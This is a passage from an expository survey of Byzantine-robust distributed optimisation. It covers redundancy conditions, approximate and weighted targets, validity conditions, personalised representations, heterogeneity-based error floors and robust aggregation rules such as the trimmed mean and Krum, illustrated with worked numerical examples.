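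Liu also describes a scheme that needs less computation, in which the server checks for faults only in randomly chosen rounds and removes any worker it finds to be faulty. This works best when the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. Schemes of this kind are unsuitable for hospitals whose records must stay on site.

Exact minimisation doesn't always require exact copies. Liu reports that Su and Vaidya later studied workers whose losses are different mixtures of the same few underlying functions. If the workers know the mixing proportions, and these form a suitable error-correcting code, an algorithm can minimise the average of the underlying functions exactly.

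**Noiseless regression.** In their regression paper, Gupta and Vaidya assume that each regular worker's data satisfy Y_i = X_i w* exactly, where X_i contains the worker's inputs, Y_i its responses, and w* the unknown parameters. Every regular worker's squared error is then zero at w*. The loss of a worker with few measurements may have many other minimisers, but the losses are redundant if the measurements of any n − 2f regular workers together determine w*.

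For example, let w* consist of two numbers, 3 and 1. Four regular workers measure the first number, the second, their sum and their difference, and get 3, 1, 4 and 2. No worker can find w* alone, but any two can find it together. If a fifth worker falsely reports that the first number plus twice the second is 9, its report conflicts with every pair of regular reports. If instead three regular workers measured only the first number and one measured only the second, a false report about the second number would conflict with just one regular report, and the other reports couldn't show which of the two was false.

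Gupta and Vaidya's algorithm for this problem is fast because it only ranks the workers' gradients by size and filters out the largest. It finds w* exactly without assuming anything about how the inputs are distributed, provided the fraction of Byzantine workers is below a threshold.

**Large models.** A model with enough parameters may fit all the regular workers' data perfectly, which gives their losses a shared minimiser. As the flat losses showed, redundancy requires more than this. A large model can fit the records of every hospital but one and still be wrong about a disease that only the remaining hospital treats. If a Byzantine worker then sends false data about that disease, the server can't tell which data is correct. The losses are redundant only if every model that fits n − 2f regular workers perfectly also fits the others.

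### How noise breaks redundancy

Redundancy requires exact equality, so almost any noise breaks it. Suppose the regular workers measure the same quantity with small errors and report 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. The three lowest reports average about 2.97 and the three highest about 3.03, so the losses aren't redundant.

The error can still be very small in practice. If the fifth worker reports 3.1, the five possible regular optima lie between 3 and 3.05, so an answer of 3.025 is wrong by at most 0.025. Gupta and Vaidya likewise find that, for regression, their algorithms have bounded error when the noise is bounded. It therefore makes sense to require only that the minimisers be close together, rather than equal.

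Real differences between the workers' data also break redundancy, as they do in the running example. Less obviously, so can a penalty on large parameters, which designers often add to prevent overfitting. For example, the losses ½(x − 3)² and (x − 3)² both have their minimum at 3, but if each worker adds the same penalty ½x², the minima move to 1.5 and 2.

### When half the workers may be Byzantine

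When f is at least half of n, even identical data doesn't make an exact solution possible. Suppose that two of four workers may be Byzantine, and that two workers report 3 while the other two report 5. The correct answer is 3 if the first pair is regular and 5 if the second pair is. The regular workers agree with each other in both cases, but the learner can't tell from the messages which pair is regular.

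An approximate guarantee fails too, because the attackers can choose how far apart the two possible optima are. If the second pair reports 5000 instead of 5, any answer is at least 2498.5 away from one of them. The breakdown point, meaning the Byzantine fraction above which no useful guarantee is possible, therefore can't exceed one half. The definition of redundancy also doesn't make sense when at least half the workers are Byzantine, because n − 2f is then zero or negative and a group of no workers would have to determine the model.

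Without a trusted server, the limit on the number of Byzantine workers can be stricter. Su and Vaidya assume that fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, because the regular workers must agree on one answer even though a Byzantine worker can send different messages to different workers. If a broadcast channel delivers the same messages to every worker, the results hold for any Byzantine minority.

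The one-half limit applies when the server has no other way to judge the reports. Liu mentions Zeno, a method in which the server has its own data samples. With enough trustworthy samples, a server could test the models 3 and 5 directly and choose the better one, even if most of the workers were Byzantine.

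## Choosing a weaker target when an exact solution is impossible

Regular workers with different data rarely have redundant losses, so a designer usually has to settle for a weaker target than the exact regular-worker optimum. The designer can stop requiring equal weights, accept an answer some distance from the optimum, or accept one that merely lies in a sensible region. The workers can also share only part of the model, so that they have fewer parameters to agree on.

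### Giving up equal weights

After proving that the exact problem has no general solution, Su and Vaidya defined two easier ones. In their Problem 2, the output must minimise

Σ w_i L_i(x), summed over the regular workers i

for some weights w_i that are at least zero and add up to 1. Nobody has to choose these weights or know them, as long as suitable ones exist. In the running example, the weighted optimum is a weighted average of 0, 2, 4 and 6, so any answer from 0 to 6 solves Problem 2. This excludes 1602.4 but still allows 0, which ignores three of the four regular workers.

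Problem 3 therefore also requires a certain number of weights to exceed a threshold. Su and Vaidya prove that no algorithm can guarantee more non-zero weights than the number of regular workers minus f. For example, suppose that four workers report 3 and one reports 8. If the 8 is false, every regular worker's optimum is 3, so the server must return 3 whatever the weights. If one of the 3s is false instead, the server receives the same messages and again returns 3. In that case, 3 is a weighted optimum only if the regular worker that reported 8 has zero weight.

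Their trimming algorithm reaches this limit. In its simplest form, each round works as follows:

1. Every worker computes its gradient at the current x and sends it to all the others.
2. The workers discard the f largest and the f smallest gradients.
3. They move x against the sum of the n − 2f gradients that remain, using step sizes that shrink over time.

With the reports 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the model settles at 4, where the gradients are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and the middle three sum to zero. This is the optimum when the regular workers have weights 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If the fifth worker reports −12 instead, the model settles at 2, and the worker with a = 6 gets no weight. Whatever the fifth worker reports, the answer stays between 2 and 4, within 1 of the regular optimum of 3.

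Trimming works even when a false gradient survives it, because that gradient must lie between regular ones. Suppose the fifth worker reports 3. At x = 3 its gradient is 0, and the algorithm discards the regular gradients 3 and −3. The surviving 0 is the average of those two, so keeping it has the same effect as splitting its weight of 1/3 equally between the two discarded workers. The four regular workers then have weights 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

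In the version where workers keep a record of past gradients, they can expel anyone whose gradients no convex loss could produce, for instance because the slope falls as x grows. Su and Vaidya prove that enough weights in this version are at least 1/n, which is 1/5 here. That bound alone would allow any answer from 1.2 to 4.8, so the algorithm does better on this example than the theorem guarantees. Su and Vaidya's later paper, *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization* (2018), gives an algorithm that still protects the maximum number of weights but has each worker send only one message per round.

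The same paper shows that the loss of weight comes from workers lying, not merely failing. If faulty workers can only crash, its target gives every regular worker full and equal weight and each crashed worker partial weight. If the fifth machine really had a = 8 and crashed during training, the answer would lie between 3 and 4.

Without a trusted server, Su and Vaidya need n > 3f, and an example with three workers shows why. Worker A has the loss x², worker B has the loss (x − 1)², and worker C is Byzantine. C behaves towards A as if its loss were x², and towards B as if it were (x − 1)². A can't tell whether B or C is lying. If B were lying, the regular workers would be A and C, whose losses both appear to have their minimum at 0, so A must return 0. By the same reasoning, B must return 1, so the two regular workers disagree. A trusted server prevents this by sending every worker the same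 model, and trimming then needs only n > 2f.

Trimming depends on putting the gradients in order, which is only possible when there is one parameter. With more parameters, a server could trim each coordinate separately, but the result may not be optimal for any weights. Suppose each loss is half the squared distance from a point, and three regular workers have the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A Byzantine worker reports (0, 0, 0). Each coordinate has one 1 and three 0s, so trimming returns (0, 0, 0). But the coordinates of any weighted average of the regular points add up to 1, so the server hasn't solved even Problem 2. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, knew of weighted guarantees beyond one dimension only for special losses, such as quadratic ones. This is a serious limitation for machine learning, where models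 have far more than one parameter.

### Accepting a distance from the optimum

Liu and colleagues keep the equal weights and give up exactness. They call an algorithm (f, ε)-resilient if, despite up to f Byzantine workers, its output x̂ satisfies

distance(x̂, argmin Σ L_i(x), summed over i in S) ≤ ε

for every group S of n − f regular workers. Allouah and colleagues later used the same name for a limit on the excess loss, but here ε is a distance between models.

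The definition covers every such group because the server can't determine how many workers are faulty. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2023), in *Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning*, point out that a Byzantine worker may behave in a way that nobody can detect, so the server must allow for the full f. This limits how small ε can be even when no worker is faulty. If all five machines in the example were regular, the answer would have to be within ε of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 at once, so ε could not be below 1.

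Liu and colleagues prefer distance to excess loss because multiplying every loss by ten multiplies the excess by ten but doesn't change which model is best. That is a fair point, but distance similarly depends on the units of the parameters. Distance can also mislead when the loss is nearly flat, because a model far from the optimum can then perform almost as well as the best one, and a hospital would probably care more about the loss.

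How small ε can be depends on (2f, ε)-redundancy, a relaxed version of 2f-redundancy. The losses have this property if, for every group of n − f workers and every subgroup of at least n − 2f of them, the minimisers of the group's total loss and the subgroup's total loss are at most ε apart. Any set of losses in the example satisfies this for some ε, so the condition measures the degree of redundancy.

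For the five machines with a = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, we compare each group of four with its subgroups of three:

| Group of four | Its optimum | Farthest optimum of a subgroup | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 4, 8 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0, 2, 6, 8 | 4 | 2.67 or 5.33 | 1.33 |
| 0, 4, 6, 8 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 4 or 6 | 1 |

The smallest ε that works for all of them is 1.5.

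Liu and colleagues prove that a deterministic algorithm can be (f, ε)-resilient only if the losses are (2f, ε)-redundant. A Byzantine machine can force an error larger than 1 by reporting a false a, even though an answer of 4 is within 1 of all five possible optima when the reports are true. For example, if the machine with a = 2 is Byzantine and reports 12, the server receives 0, 4, 6, 8 and 12. The regular optimum is 4.5 if the 12 is false and 7.5 if the 0 is false, so any answer is off by at least 1.5 in one of these cases. If the fifth machine is Byzantine instead, the four regular losses give a distance of 1, and a report of 8 forces this error, as in the running example.

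In the other direction, Liu and colleagues prove that (2f, ε)-redundancy is enough to achieve an error of at most 2ε, which is 3 here. Like the procedure for exact redundancy, their algorithm goes through every group of n − f workers. For each group, it finds the largest distance between the group's optimum and the optimum of any subgroup of n − 2f workers. It returns the optimum of the group for which this distance is smallest. The chosen group shares at least n − 2f workers with the regular ones. The output is within ε of the shared workers' optimum, which is within ε of the regular workers' optimum, so the error is at most 2ε.

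On the reports 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, two groups tie at a distance of 1, so the algorithm returns either 3 or 5. The answer 5 is off by 2, which is worse than returning 4. The algorithm is meant to prove a bound, and a server that knows ε can do better when there is a single parameter and the minimisers are unique. The server can keep every group whose optimum is within ε of the optima of all its subgroups, and return the midpoint between the lowest and highest optimum of the groups it keeps. Any two of these groups share n − 2f workers, so their optima are at most 2ε apart and the midpoint is within ε of each.

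Checking every group is too slow for large systems, so Liu and colleagues also analyse gradient descent with simple filters. One filter discards the f gradients with the largest norms in each round. For losses with the same curvature as those in the example, its error is guaranteed to be at most 10ε, or 15, which is larger than the whole range of reports. The guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the workers may be Byzantine. This bound is for the worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller.

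Waiting for fewer workers raises ε further. In their 2023 paper, the same three researchers let the server skip up to r slow workers, so subgroups can be as small as n − r − 2f. With one slow and one Byzantine worker in the example, a subgroup can have only two members, and ε doubles to 3. For instance, the optimum is 4 for the group 0, 2, 6 and 8 but 1 for the pair 0 and 2.

### Restricting where the output may lie

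Given the regular workers' messages, a validity condition specifies a region that must contain the server's output. It makes no assumption about how similar the data are. Unlike the other targets in this section, it applies to a single aggregation step, so it constrains the algorithm without specifying what the final model minimises.

The classical version, convex validity, requires the output to be a weighted average of the regular vectors. For losses like those in the three-parameter example, this is the same as Problem 2. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) considers it unsuitable for large models because it requires f < n/(d + 1), where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, tolerating one Byzantine worker would take more than a million workers.

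One proposed condition, ball validity, requires the output to lie in the smallest ball that contains all the regular vectors, rather than in the set of their weighted averages. In the three-parameter example, the ball is centred at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with a radius of about 0.82. The trimmed output (0, 0, 0) is about 0.58 from the centre, so it satisfies ball validity although it violates convex validity. Exact ball validity can still be impossible when most workers are regular. For a model with two parameters, it is impossible if three of seven workers are Byzantine.

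Cambus and colleagues therefore let the output lie within c times the ball's radius from its centre. For any Byzantine minority, they show that a server can always achieve some c below √2. It finds the smallest ball around every group of n − f vectors and picks the point that comes closest to satisfying all of them, relative to their radii. This again means going through every group, so they also calculate what cheaper rules guarantee:

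| Rule | Factor c | 10 Byzantine of 100 | 40 Byzantine of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the n − f vectors with the smallest diameter | 1 + 2f/(n − f) | 1.22 | 2.33 |
| Geometric median (the point with the least total distance to all vectors) | 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 2.25 | 6 |
| Medoid (the received vector with the least total distance to the others) | (3n − 2f)/(n − 2f) | 3.5 | 11 |

The paper describes these factors as constants, but the last two grow without limit as the Byzantine share approaches one half.

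The condition also implies that the output is at most (c + 1) radii from the regular average. This bound can be weak because the most extreme regular worker determines the size of the ball. If 99 regular workers report 3 and another reports 103, the ball stretches from 3 to 103, so an output of 103 would be valid even though the regular average is 4. Ball validity is therefore useful for ruling out wild outputs, but it doesn't ensure that the output represents most workers.

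### Sharing less of the model

All the targets so far require every worker to use the same model. Much of the difficulty comes from this requirement, and if the workers are hospitals with different patients, a single model may suit none of them well.

Suppose each worker fits a model to predict y from z, and its data follow y = 3z + a, with a = 0, 2, 4 or 6 for the four regular workers. A common model needs one slope and one offset, but the regular workers' offsets differ. If each worker keeps its own offset and shares only the slope, all four regular workers report 3. A false report of 8 can then do no harm, because the losses are 2f-redundant in the slope.

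Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, develop this idea for neural networks. The shared part is a representation, a function with parameters B that turns raw inputs into useful features. Each worker adds a personal head h_i, a linear map from those features to predictions. The objective is the average regular loss

(1/|R|) Σ L_i(h_i, B), summed over i in R

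In each round, every worker fits its head to its own data with B fixed, then computes the gradient for B on a separate batch. The server combines only these gradients, using a robust rule. A Byzantine worker can therefore damage another worker's head only through B.

The main theorem contains no permanent error from differing data. The remaining errors shrink with more rounds or more data per worker. This requires several assumptions:

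- Some single representation, combined with the right heads, fits every regular worker's data up to random noise.
- Training starts close to that representation and stays close to it.
- The robust rule has a small enough robustness coefficient κ, which limits how far its output can be from the regular average relative to the spread of the regular inputs.

The limit on κ becomes much stricter when the regular workers' data, taken together, contain little information about some part of B, as can happen when some data are rare. If only one hospital treats a disease that needs its own features, that hospital has little influence on the average, and the theorem may hold only if there are hardly any Byzantine workers.

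Toso and colleagues compare their method with robust training of one common model, using 50 regular and 5 Byzantine workers per round. On the image dataset CIFAR-10 under the mimic attack, their method raises average accuracy on the workers' own test data from about 47% to 88.5%. But each worker has images from only two of the ten classes, so a personal head has a much easier task than the common model. If a worker's two classes were equally common, guessing between them would score 50%. The gain therefore can't all be attributed to robustness, and a worker training alone would be a more informative baseline.

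The test on exam scores from 139 schools is more convincing because the data is naturally split between workers. In this test, the method reduces the squared error of the common model by 3.5% to 17.7%, depending on the attack and the robust rule. It also beats predicting each school's own average.

Workers can also share a starting point instead of a representation, with each then training further on its own data. In the running example, a worker that starts at s and takes one step of size ½ ends halfway between s and its own a. The best common start is still 3. If a Byzantine worker moves it to 4, the regular workers' total loss after the step rises from 2.5 to 3. That is an increase of 0.5, compared with 2 when all workers use the common model directly. Personal training reduces the damage here, but the best start still differs between workers.

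Personal parts have their own drawbacks. Other workers' data can improve B, but each head must be learned from one worker's data, so a small hospital may end up with a poor one. A new hospital also has no complete model until it trains a head.

### Comparing the targets

| Target | Regular workers it may neglect | What it assumes | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for some weights | Up to f of them, completely | Convex losses and, in general, a single parameter | Not which workers received weight |
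| Within ε of the regular optimum | Those whose removal moves the optimum only slightly | Losses redundant enough for a small ε | An upper limit on ε, given complete losses |
| Within c radii of the regular vectors' centre | Possibly most of them, if one is extreme | A Byzantine minority | The factor c, by going through all groups |
| Shared representation with personal heads | Those that alone hold information needed for B | One representation that suits everyone | Each worker's own results on new data |

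All these checks depend on the bound f being right. For the distance target, the server can calculate ε for every group of n − f reported losses and take the largest value. If exactly f workers are Byzantine, the regular workers form one of these groups, so their ε can't exceed this limit. But an attacker can make the limit uselessly large. If the fifth worker reports 8000, the limit is 1999.5, although the regular workers' ε is 1.

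The weighted target gives the strongest guarantees about individual workers, but it is hard to extend to the models people actually train. Ball validity is easy to extend but guarantees little about the average. A limit on distance or excess loss is therefore the most useful target for one common model with many parameters, provided the designer has reason to believe the regular workers are similar. If the workers differ, they may not need a common model at all. Giving each worker a personal part of the model can remove a disagreement that the other targets only limit, and each hospital can test the result on its own patients without trusting anyone else's report.

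## Calculating the error that differing data makes unavoidable

A designer who accepts a limit on the excess loss needs to know how low that limit can go. The lowest possible limit depends on how much the regular workers' data differ and how many workers may be Byzantine, so the designer can estimate it before choosing a method. The error floor is the error that remains no matter how long training runs.

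The (2f, ε)-redundancy of Liu and colleagues gives a lower bound on the error, but calculating ε requires finding the exact minimisers for a huge number of groups of workers. Most recent papers instead measure how much the regular workers' gradients differ.

### Measuring the disagreement between regular workers

As before, L_R is the average loss of the regular workers. Write ∇ for a gradient and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. The regular losses satisfy (G, B)-dissimilarity if, at every model x,

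average of ‖∇L_i(x) − ∇L_R(x)‖² over i in R ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_R(x)‖²

The left side is the mean squared distance of the regular gradients from their average. In the running example, the regular gradients are x, x − 2, x − 4 and x − 6, and their average is x − 3. Their distances from the average are 3, 1, 1 and 3 at every x, so the left side is always (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The example therefore has G² = 5 and B = 0.

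G measures the disagreement at the regular optimum. The average gradient is zero there, so the term with B disappears and G² alone has to bound the disagreement. B measures how fast the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from the optimum. In the example, the disagreement doesn't grow because all four losses have the same curvature, so moving x by 1 changes every gradient by 1.

B becomes positive when some workers' data are more informative about a parameter than others'. Suppose two regular workers have the loss (x − 3)², and the other two have data that don't depend on x, so their losses are flat. The gradients are 2(x − 3) for the first two workers and 0 for the other two, and their average is x − 3. Each gradient differs from the average by |x − 3|, so G = 0 and B = 1. If only one regular worker in five had relevant data, B would be 2.

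### A floor proportional to the Byzantine fraction

In the paper that introduced the mimic attack, Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound for the case B = 0. Let δ be the Byzantine fraction and μ the least curvature of the regular losses. For any algorithm, including a randomised one, there are strongly convex losses with dissimilarity at most G² on which its expected excess loss is at least of order

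δG²/μ

The proof again uses the fact that the server cannot tell a false report from an unusual regular one. Suppose that four workers report 0 and one reports 8. The optimum for the regular workers is 0 if the 8 is false, and 2 if one of the zeros is false. Any answer the server gives therefore has an average excess loss of at least ½ in one of these cases.

The regular reports 0, 0, 0 and 8 have G² = 12. If we replace the 8 with 16, G² quadruples to 48 and the unavoidable excess quadruples to 2. For n workers, f of them Byzantine, and a curvature of 1, the same calculation gives an excess of G²/8 times f/(n − 2f). Further rounds of training can't reduce this excess, because the server already has every loss exactly.

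This floor is for the least favourable data with a given G, so it can be too high or too low for a particular problem. For G² = 5, n = 5 and f = 1, the formula gives 0.21. But with the reports 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, any answer is at least 1 away from 3 or from 5, so the median's excess of ½ is the smallest possible.

The formula is too pessimistic when no small group of workers accounts for most of the spread. In the lower bound, a few outlying workers produce all of the spread, which is very unlikely when workers sample from one well-behaved distribution. Yin and colleagues considered this case, and their squared error from Byzantine workers is of order δ² times the spread instead of δ times. With a tenth of the workers Byzantine, that is ten times smaller.

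### Why B = 0 rules out least-squares regression

A bound with B = 0 requires the disagreement to stay below the same G² at every model. Allouah and colleagues show that ordinary regression can violate this with just two workers that have one data point each. The model predicts a response as x times the input. One worker has the input 1 and the response 0, so its loss is ½x². The other has the input 0 and the response 1, so its loss is ½ whatever x is.

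Their gradients are x and 0, so the mean squared distance from the average is x²/4. This grows without limit as x grows, so no G is large enough. But with B = 1, the condition holds even for G = 0, because the average gradient is x/2 and its square is also x²/4.

The problem also arises in less extreme examples. In one-parameter regression, the curvature of a worker's loss is the average of its squared inputs. This average can differ between two regular workers, such as two hospitals with patients of different ages. Their gradients then move apart as x grows, so no bound with B = 0 can hold for every x.

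Robust training can still work on such problems. Allouah and colleagues trained a regression model with seven regular and three Byzantine workers, giving each regular worker a single data point. Training succeeded under the attacks they tried, although theory that assumes B = 0 does not cover this case. They also estimated the constants for a digit classifier with and without B, and the error bound was far larger when B was fixed at zero. Allowing a positive B therefore extends the theory to more problems and can give a more useful estimate of the error.

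### How uneven information lowers the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues prove a lower bound that includes B. They assume that the average regular loss is strongly convex with least curvature μ, that its gradient can't change arbitrarily fast, and that G is positive. An algorithm can then guarantee an excess loss of at most ε on all such problems only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and

ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f G² / (n − (2 + B²) f)

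The first condition gives the breakdown point, which is one half only when B = 0. Setting B = 0 in the second recovers the formula from the example with four zeros. The table shows both effects. Its last two columns give f/(n − (2 + B²)f), which multiplies G²/(8μ) in the floor.

| B | Breakdown point | Multiplier with 10 Byzantine of 100 | Multiplier with 16 Byzantine of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.24 |
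| 1 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 4 |

When B is 2, going from 10 to 16 Byzantine workers makes the floor 16 times higher, and one more makes any guarantee impossible.

The proof again uses two situations that look identical to the server, but this time the losses have different curvatures:

1. One group of f workers has the loss (α/2)‖x − z‖², and another group of f has (α/2)‖x‖². The other n − 2f workers have the nearly flat loss ‖x‖²/(2K), where K is large.
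2. Either group of f workers may be Byzantine. It sends the same messages in both cases.
3. If the group centred on 0 is Byzantine, the regular optimum is close to z, because the nearly flat losses have little effect on it. If the group centred on z is Byzantine, the optimum is 0. Any answer is therefore far from at least one optimum when z is far from 0.
4. A larger K allows a larger z. The flat losses have small gradients even far from their minima, so ‖z‖² can grow in proportion to K without breaking the limit set by G.
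5. Only B can stop K from growing, since it limits how much the curvatures may differ. If B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, it sets no upper limit on K, and the error can be arbitrarily large. Rearranging that condition gives f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). If B is smaller, K has an upper limit, and choosing K carefully below it gives the formula for ε.

With five workers, one of them Byzantine, this is like having one worker report 3 and another report 3000 while the other three have almost no information about the answer. A single attacker can then contradict the only regular worker that has relevant information.

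In the example with flat losses, if a fifth of the regular workers have equally informative data about a parameter and the rest have none, B is 2 and the breakdown point is 1/6. The condition f/n < 1/6 holds exactly when informed regular workers outnumber Byzantine ones, which redundancy also requires. With 16 Byzantine workers out of 100, a fifth of the 84 regular workers is 16.8, which is more than 16. With 17 Byzantine workers, a fifth of the remaining 83 is 16.6, which is less than 17.

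Allouah and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on ten regular workers, each with images of a single digit, while Byzantine workers sent gradients with the sign reversed. They tried four robust rules, all with the same preprocessing step. All four failed once there were four or more Byzantine workers, which is when Byzantine workers made up more than a quarter of the total. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't confirm the exact formula, because another method might have worked with four Byzantine workers.

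**Better guarantees for particular problems.** The theorem concerns the worst problem with a given G and B, so an algorithm may tolerate more attackers when the designer knows more about the problem. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks the disagreement during training and gives a convergence bound for regression with any Byzantine minority. This needn't contradict the theorem, because the error in the proof becomes unlimited only when z can be arbitrarily far away. A bound that depends on the distance between the workers' solutions could still be finite.

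**Estimating B.** A designer rarely knows B, and a crude estimate can make robust learning look hopeless. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that one can always take

B² = 2M/μ − 1

where M is the greatest curvature of any regular worker's loss. In the running example, this gives B = 1 and a breakdown point of one third, although the true values are 0 and one half. If M/μ is 100, it gives a breakdown point of 1/201.

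*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives the alternative B² = 2Δ²/μ², where Δ is the largest difference in curvature between two regular workers. This correctly gives B = 0 for the running example. If Δ is half of μ, it gives a breakdown point of 0.4, even when M/μ is 100. Both estimates set G² to twice the mean squared regular gradient at the optimum, so G² is 10 in the example instead of 5. As with redundancy, the designer has to get these numbers from knowledge of the data or from trusted earlier runs.

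Allouah and colleagues show that gradient descent with a suitable robust rule achieves an error within a constant factor of the lower bound, so the bound is nearly the best possible. However, the rules they know of break down at a Byzantine fraction smaller than 1/(2 + B²).

### When the floor is zero

The formula gives a floor of zero when G = 0. This requires every regular worker's gradient to be zero at the regular optimum, as happens when a large model fits all of those workers' data perfectly.

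Karimireddy and colleagues prove that robust training can then reach a point where the average regular gradient is zero. As the model improves, the regular gradients all shrink towards zero, so a large false gradient stands out more. An attacker can still send small false gradients, but they do less harm.

Their guarantee also requires B² < 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant that depends on the robust rule. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, B² must be below 0.17 even with c = 1, whereas the breakdown point of Allouah and colleagues would allow any B² below 8. Karimireddy and colleagues say that G = 0 typically holds in realistic settings, but their theorem would still require the bound on B².

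When G = 0 and the losses are convex, the condition on B implies 2f-redundancy. Suppose that n − 2f regular workers are all at their minimum at some point y that isn't a regular optimum. The other f regular workers then produce the whole regular gradient at y, so the mean squared distance is at least (n − 2f)/f times the squared average gradient, and B² must be at least (n − 2f)/f. Below the breakdown point, B² is smaller than that, so no such y can exist.

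The reverse isn't true. Suppose two of six workers are Byzantine and the four regular losses all have their minimum at 3, with curvatures 100, 1, 1 and 1. Any two regular workers determine the answer, so the losses are redundant and an exact solution is possible. But B² is about 2.8, so 1/(2 + B²) is 0.21, well below the Byzantine fraction of one third. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a positive G. Redundancy depends only on whether the minimisers agree, whereas B also depends on how steeply each worker's loss rises away from them.

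Xiang and colleagues set aside the case G = 0, arguing that any deviation would expose a Byzantine worker as an outlier. This argument is reasonable if every regular loss has a single minimiser, which is one of the cases they describe. The argument fails when most losses are flat, because the one informed regular worker then looks as unusual as the attacker.

### What more rounds, data or workers can change

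The floor is only part of the error in a real training run. Karimireddy and colleagues give an upper bound on the average squared gradient during training that separates the floor from two errors that shrink over time. One comes from stopping early and falls in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The other comes from mini-batch noise and is of order

√((cδ + 1/n)/T)

The noise therefore disappears with enough rounds, provided each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of only the latest. Adding workers reduces the 1/n term but not the cδ term, so it helps only until 1/n is small compared with cδ. The table also includes the error from finite datasets, which Yin and colleagues analysed for workers whose data come from the same source.

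| Source of error | More rounds | More data per worker | More workers, same Byzantine fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Removes it | No help | No help |
| Mini-batch noise | Removes it | Helps only through bigger mini-batches | Helps up to a point |
| Finite datasets | No help | Removes it | Helps up to a point |
| Different data sources | No help | No help | No help |

Adding regular workers lowers the floor if their data differ no more than the existing workers' data. With one Byzantine worker and B = 0, going from 5 workers to 50 reduces f/(n − 2f) from 1/3 to 1/48. Otherwise the designer has to reduce G, for example by letting each worker keep its own version of the part of the model on which the workers disagree.

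Similar losses can also make training much faster without changing the floor. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* treats the output of a robust rule as the true regular gradient plus an error. The part of the error that depends on G stays the same size throughout training and causes the floor. The part that depends on B shrinks with the gradient, so it slows training but doesn't prevent convergence unless it is too large.

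Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to M/μ. The paper's method, PIGS, needs a number proportional to Δ/μ, which can be far smaller. For PIGS, the server needs an easily computed stand-in for the average regular loss, such as the loss on a small clean dataset or on one trusted worker's data. In each round, the server uses the workers' messages to correct this stand-in, then solves a small optimisation problem with it. If all the workers draw m data points from the same source, PIGS can cut the number of rounds by a factor of up to about √m, which is 100 when each worker has 10,000 points.

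The paper also analyses an accelerated method, which needs only about √(M/μ) rounds but tolerates fewer Byzantine workers. In the worst case, ordinary gradient descent tolerates a Byzantine fraction of order μ/M, and the accelerated method only (μ/M)^1.5. If M/μ is 100, then ignoring constants, acceleration cuts the rounds from 100 to 10 but the tolerable fraction from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. In experiments on handwritten digits, PIGS was much faster than gradient descent and about as robust, while the accelerated methods were less robust. With 40 regular workers and one attacker, the excess loss settled above zero, as the lower bound predicts.

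Protecting the workers' privacy raises the floor further. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) consider workers who hide individual records from a curious server. Let d be the number of parameters, m the number of records per worker, and p the privacy parameter, where a smaller p means stricter privacy. Ignoring logarithms, they prove a lower bound of order d/(p²nm²) + (f/n)/(p²m²) + (f/n)G² for estimating a mean. The first term is the error from privacy alone, the second is the extra error from combining privacy with robustness, and the third is the usual floor. More records per worker reduce both privacy terms. Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead let a trusted server add the noise and protect each worker's entire dataset. Their lower bound on the squared gradient adds a term of order dG²/(p²(n − f)²) to the usual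 (f/n)G², again ignoring logarithms. More records per worker don't reduce this term, because in the worst case a worker's records are all copies of one another. More regular workers reduce it, but Xiang and colleagues find that the privacy error dominates once d is at least about as large as n. Most neural networks have far more parameters than there are workers, so a group of hospitals that needs this kind of privacy may lose more accuracy to the noise than to the attackers.

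## Pursuing the objective with robust aggregation

The most common way to pursue the regular-worker objective is to change one step of distributed SGD. The server still sends out the model and the workers still return gradients, but the server combines them with a robust aggregation rule instead of averaging them. This rule is a function of the n received vectors whose output should be close to the average of the regular workers' vectors, even though the server does not know which workers are regular. The server only estimates the objective's gradient and never evaluates the objective itself, so the error of that estimate determines how close the model gets to the regular optimum.

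### Four common rules

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values received for each parameter.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values of each parameter and averages the other n − 2f.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n vectors. No formula gives this point, so the server starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the vectors, where the weight of each vector is one divided by its distance from the current guess. Ruan and colleagues run 50 of these steps in every round.
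- Krum returns one of the received vectors. The server scores each vector by adding up its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, leaving out roughly the f farthest vectors, and picks the vector with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring vectors.

With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. On the reports 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, both medians and the trimmed mean return 4. Under Krum, if each score leaves out only the farthest vector, the reports 2, 4 and 6 tie at 24. If the server always broke the tie in favour of 6, the model would end up at 6, three away from the regular optimum.

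### Measuring a rule by its worst error

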